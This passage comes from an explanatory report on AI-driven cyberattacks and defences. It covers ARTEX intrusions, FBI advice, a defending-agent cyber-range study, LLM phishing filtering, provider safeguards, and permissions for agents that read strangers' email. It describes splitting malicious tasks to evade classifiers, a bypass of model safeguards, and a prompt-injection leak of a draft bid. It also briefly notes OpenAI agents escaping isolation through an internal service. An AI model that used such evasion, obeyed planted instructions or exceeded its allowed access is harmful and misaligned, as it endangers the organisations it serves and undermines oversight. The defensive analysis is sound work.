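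The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, but North Korea denies involvement. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE also posed as recruiters to get into cryptocurrency companies, but fake job offers are common among North Korean groups, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection. Binance describes its findings as preliminary and has asked outside security firms to review them.

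## What the evidence says about defences

Researchers have tested a few defences against AI agents, and incident reports describe several others stopping real attacks. Much of the official advice is backed by neither tests nor incident reports, though it usually follows from how the attacks work. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to speed up what they already did, so the older defences still apply, but they have to cover more systems and work faster.

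### Sign-in methods that resist phishing

A passkey is a cryptographic key on a person's phone or computer that works only with the genuine website. Someone who lands on a fake login page has no password to type, and the attacker gets nothing to reuse. One-time codes protect less well, because an attacker can collect the code through a fake page and use it within seconds.

The evidence for stronger sign-in comes from incidents. The attackers who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls relied on accounts without multi-factor authentication, so even a basic second sign-in step would have made their guessed passwords much less useful. HSToday's *The Changing Cyber Threat Landscape* claims that phishing-resistant sign-in and strict control over which apps can connect to accounts protected organisations against APT29, the Russian group also known as Midnight Blizzard. The article gives no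 figures and names no organisations, so it is weak evidence.

APT29's methods also show why the second measure matters. The group persuaded people to approve an app's access to their account, or to create a separate password for an app that can't handle a second sign-in step. A passkey prevents neither, because the victim signs in to the genuine site and then gives the attacker access. Device code phishing, which grew sharply in 2026, works similarly. A company can require an administrator to approve new apps and can switch off device code sign-in for staff who don't need it, but people will wait longer for tools they want. Passkeys also don't help when the victim runs malware, as the Binance engineer did during his fake job interview.

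### Faster patching

FBI officials said in September 2026 that people now discover flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch more often, according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. Incidents support more frequent patching. The FortiGate attackers failed against patched software, and most of the growth in exploited flaws in 2026 came from flaws that already had a patch.

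A faulty patch can stop a business just as an attack can, so companies test patches before installing them. An automated system such as exploit_agent writes its exploit during that delay. None of the evidence measures how many break-ins a company avoids by patching in a day instead of a week.

Patching also doesn't stop attackers who log in with stolen credentials. The methods the FBI observed in the ARTEX attacks include many flaws in web applications as well as stolen credentials, so Todd's description of the attacks in *FBI ARTEX Alert* as "logging in, not breaking in" is too simple. Some of those applications were probably built in-house, and their owners have to find the flaws themselves because no software maker will send out a patch.

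### The FBI's advice, step by step

The FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes what ARTEX agents did at each stage of an intrusion. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) and Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* summarise the recommendations. The table matches each recommendation to a step it would interrupt.

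| Recommendation | Observed step it would interrupt | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| List every application that faces the internet, including old ones and suppliers' | Entering through forgotten portals and staff apps | Recommended only |
| Allow administrative access only from trusted networks | Signing in with weak administrator passwords | Incidents: the FortiGate attackers needed login pages open to the internet |
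| Monitor cloud accounts, connected apps and their permissions | Adding a new credential to an existing app to keep access | Recommended only |
| Detect abnormal use of important portals and interfaces | Sending hundreds of requests to find hidden pages | Practice networks: defenders spotted noisy agents |
| Search code for exposed passwords and keys | Using an administrator password left in a website's code | Recommended only |
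| Give apps that serve several customers minimal permissions | Moving from a supplier into its customers' systems | Recommended only |
| Keep sign-in and audit records | None, but they show afterwards what the attackers reached | Incidents: investigators relied on such records |

Measures marked "recommended only" can still be effective. For example, an attacker can't sign in with a password that the owner has already found and cancelled. But nobody has measured how many attacks a company would avoid by taking these measures. The inventory is probably the most laborious item, because departments set up systems without telling each other, and it blocks nothing until someone repairs or switches off what it turns up.

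Saving evidence and containing an attack can conflict in an emergency. Soha reports that the FBI wants organisations to save evidence before they cancel stolen credentials, but without delaying urgent containment. A company that already copies its logs automatically to a separate system can cancel the credentials immediately without losing those logs.

The alert also reports that ARTEX agents tried several ways of reaching domain controllers, the machines that manage accounts across a Windows network, but endpoint protection (security software on the individual machines) blocked them. During internal reconnaissance, the agents listed Windows machines that lacked one such product, so a few unprotected computers can undo much of the benefit. Even full coverage may not stay effective. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents built malware and tested it against three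 endpoint products before the attacker deployed ransomware.

### Request limits and alarms

One large incident, the ConnectWise attack, is good evidence for limiting failed logins. Account lockouts there stopped nearly all of the password guessing. However, lockouts also shut out staff who mistype their passwords, and an attacker can trigger them on purpose to disrupt a company.

The same attack shows where limits fail. The stolen credential worked the first time, so each customer may have seen only one or two new sign-ins. The sweep was obvious only to a company that could watch many customers at once, such as Microsoft or Huntress.

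ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alarms, but the FBI warns that its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. Cloud attacks can be even faster. *AWS Security Digest #260* summarises experiments in which agents went from a leaked Amazon cloud key to stealing files in about a minute. An alarm that relies on an analyst to respond won't stop a theft that fast, although it may limit what follows.

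Legal 500 therefore suggests that companies consider automating or pre-authorising some emergency steps, such as disconnecting a machine or cancelling a credential. A false alarm could then shut down something essential. Otto (2026) reports in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI began a 90-day campaign on 30 November about how to contain an intrusion without interrupting essential services.

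### Defending agents

An AI defender might be able to respond at an attacker's speed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an attacking agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 against practice networks, first with no defenders and then with defending agents. The table shows the results when the defenders also ran on Opus 4.6.

| Practice network | Defence | What the attacker took |
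|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | One agent on a key machine | 4 of 6 flags |
| | An agent on every machine, or one controlling them all | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One agent on one machine, in three positions | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| | An agent on every machine, or one controlling them all | 0 of 30 flags |
| Enterprise range | None | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes |
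| | A team of agents | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Military range | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over five sessions |
| | A team of agents | No machines in 6 hours 53 minutes |

Defending a single machine barely helped, because the attacker found the same flaw on the machine next to it. One defending agent with control of the whole network did as well as an agent on every machine, and it cost under $3 in model fees.

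The defenders that got perfect scores in the 30-machine network blocked so much traffic that no server could be reached. The scoring did not account for this, but a company that did the same would cut off its customers as well as the thief.

In the enterprise range, the defender changed the passwords for the whole network but left the factory login on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords. The attacker read them there and took over the network's accounts. The drop from 11 machines to 6 is also weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because the attacker had reached only 6 in an earlier undefended session, when some workstations crashed.

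The military range gives the best example of an active defence. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. Without a defender, the attacker took 16 machines, but it needed about 48 hours, so its individual sessions are a fairer comparison. It took 3 machines in the first, which lasted about four hours, and 8 in one that lasted more than eleven. A smaller defending model also kept the attacker out, even though it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mainly credit the strong passwords and login limits that the range already had. In the enterprise range, which lacked these, the same small model locked itself out and the attacker took 11 machines.

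The test was small, with one run for each defending model in each of the two larger ranges. In those ranges, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. These advantages are not unreasonable, because real security teams also know their own networks and have far longer to prepare. But because of the head start, much of the benefit came from ordinary hardening, which a company can do before anyone attacks. The researchers work for the companies that make the agent software and supplied the larger ranges, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

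### Language models as phishing filters

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models can detect phishing. They gave 381 emails, 363 of them phishing, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and counted an email as detected when the model gave it a suspicion score above 50 per cent.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent to the study's volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
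| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the model that wrote them |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Everyday phishing from public collections | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate (false alarms) | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing overall, and everything it missed was everyday phishing. This is odd, because those messages should be the easiest to filter. Most of the AI-written emails came from the same set of writing instructions, so the near-perfect result covers less variety than 363 emails suggest. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, but a message from a colleague's hijacked mailbox would come from a genuine address.

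The false-alarm result is the weakest part of the test. Claude made no errors on 18 legitimate emails, but with so few emails its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 18 per cent. Small differences in this rate matter a lot because most email is legitimate. If a company receives 10,000 emails and 100 of them are phishing, a filter that catches 97 per cent of the phishing and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate emails produces 97 correct alerts and 99 false ones. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent, it produces 495 false alerts, and staff will soon start to ignore them.

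In a smaller trial of five models, detection improved when researchers asked the models directly whether an email was suspicious. But one of them, Mistral, then flagged many legitimate messages, so the choice of model evidently matters as much as the method.

Screening emails with an AI model costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that most models would already save more than they cost. But the defender has to pay to screen every message, so if 1 email in 100 is phishing, screening costs 30 to 90 cents per phishing email, while the attacker pays about 4 cents to write one. Cheaper filters can remove the obvious cases first and leave the doubtful ones to the model. Because the model reads text from strangers, it should have no tools that an attacker could misuse by planting instructions in an email.

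### What AI companies can do

AI companies block dangerous requests with classifiers, ban accounts that break the rules, and can reserve their models' strongest hacking capabilities for verified security professionals. The evidence on how well these measures work is mixed, and most of it comes from the companies.

Refusals do little against phishing. Heiding and colleagues got past them with little effort, and the models never refused to research the recipients. The researchers point out that a good phishing email and a legitimate one differ only in the sender's intentions, so a stricter filter would also block honest marketing and recruitment.

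Intrusion gives a classifier more evidence of misuse than phishing does, but attackers can split the work into small tasks, as the 2025 espionage group did. A classifier that judged each request separately could easily miss such a campaign, so the company has to look at an account's activity as a whole.

Anthropic has found no one using its most powerful models for malicious hacking. However, Amazon reported a way around those models' extra safeguards in 2026, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a page from a security training organisation. The US government then ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models on 12 June. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the order. All users, including defenders who relied on the models, lost access for at least 18 days.

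Bans interrupt attacks, but a count of banned accounts doesn't show how many attackers escaped notice or came back under another name. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* describes how the attackers in the 2025 campaign posed as a legitimate security firm. Verified access is meant to address this by having the AI company check who the customer is, instead of relying on the model to judge whether such claims are true. No published test shows how well these checks keep attackers out. They will probably exclude some honest independent researchers, and they fail if a criminal steals a verified firm's account or key.

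Attackers can also get around these measures by using open-weight models, as many ARTEX users do, or stolen keys. The measures offer little protection against the use of AI to write phishing emails, since the small open-weight models in the Braunschweig experiment were already good enough for that task.

The case against provider safeguards is weaker for difficult intrusions. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by several months in AISI's tests, and defenders can use that time to find and patch flaws with the stronger models. Stolen access takes money or effort to get, may stop working without warning and still leaves a record with the provider. A provider that sees attackers preparing can warn the target, but it can't see them if they run the model on their own computer. Spending limits on keys wouldn't prevent theft, but they could greatly reduce a loss that might otherwise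 reach $100,000 in a day.

### Permissions for a company's own agents

Even perfect safeguards against attackers' accounts wouldn't protect a company whose own agent follows a stranger's instructions. CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies published a guide to this problem, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which makes recommendations but doesn't report test results. According to TechNation, the risks it covers include agents that gather more permissions than they need and records that make their actions hard to reconstruct. National Law Review describes its main advice as fitting agents into an organisation's existing security arrangements.

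**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its job requires. A Teleport study, reported in *Infosecurity Magazine*, found that 76 per cent of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, 4.5 times the rate at other organisations. But Teleport sells access controls, and the finding is only a correlation. Organisations that grant permissions freely may be careless in other ways. A better argument for least privilege is that an agent can't leak a file it can't open. The drawback is that the agent will fail at some legitimate jobs, and after each failure people will be tempted to add a permission and never remove it.

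**Short-lived credentials kept outside the agent** make theft less useful. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes two designs for Amazon's cloud. In one, the agent holds only fake keys, and a separate program checks each request, signs it with the real key and logs it. In the other, a separate program keeps temporary keys in memory, so there is no key file for malware to find. The digest doesn't report tests of either design against attackers. Both add software that someone has to maintain and defend. Neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing the permissions it already has, and a key that expires after an hour doesn't prevent a theft that takes a minute.

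**An isolated machine** limits the damage when an agent runs a harmful command. Some evidence for isolation comes from a restricted coding environment in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction. Isolation is inconvenient because agents need files, packages and test systems from outside. Each connection is also a possible way out, and OpenAI's agents used an internal service this way in July 2026.

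**Restricted outbound connections** remove the third part of Willison's dangerous combination. An agent that can contact only a short list of addresses has trouble sending stolen data to a stranger. The restriction barely hinders an agent that prepares monthly accounts, but it would prevent most of the work of one that researches the open web. The defence fails when an approved service also accepts messages or files from outsiders, as most email and file-sharing services do.

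**Human confirmation** can stop an action that all the other measures allow, as the maintainer's refusal did in AISI's test. But people also approve things they shouldn't, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June and as victims of device code phishing do. Someone who gets 100 requests a day will probably stop reading them, so the company should require confirmation only for the few actions that are hard to undo.

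### An email assistant before and after

The architecture firm whose assistant leaked a draft bid could change its permissions as follows.

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reads the whole mailbox | Reads the past week's messages |
| Files | Searches all shared files | Searches one folder of brochures and price lists |
| Sending | Sends anything to anyone | Sends one fixed acknowledgement; the office manager approves everything else |
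| Links | Opens any link | Opens none |
| Login | Mailbox password saved on the computer | One-hour key that a separate program holds |

Suppose the fake flooring supplier writes again, and the model makes the same mistake and requests a search for the draft bid. The scaffold blocks the search because the bids are in another folder. If the model then writes a reply, the manager sees the text, the recipient's address and a note that the firm has never written to that address. The fixed acknowledgement can't include the bid because the agent can't change its wording.

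The agent still reads strangers' mail, sees private messages and can send replies, so under Meta's Rule of Two it needs human supervision. The manager provides this by approving each reply. If the agent drafts 12 replies a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, she spends four minutes on them. If she also had to approve every search and every opened message, perhaps 150 requests a day in total, she would need 50 minutes and would soon be approving requests without reading them.

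The agent could still leak the draft bid if a colleague has emailed it to her, because it can read her mailbox and put the figures in a reply. Her approval would then be the only barrier, and she could easily miss a price in the third paragraph. The firm could prevent most such leaks by having staff send each other links to bids, which the agent can't open, and keep the figures out of their emails.
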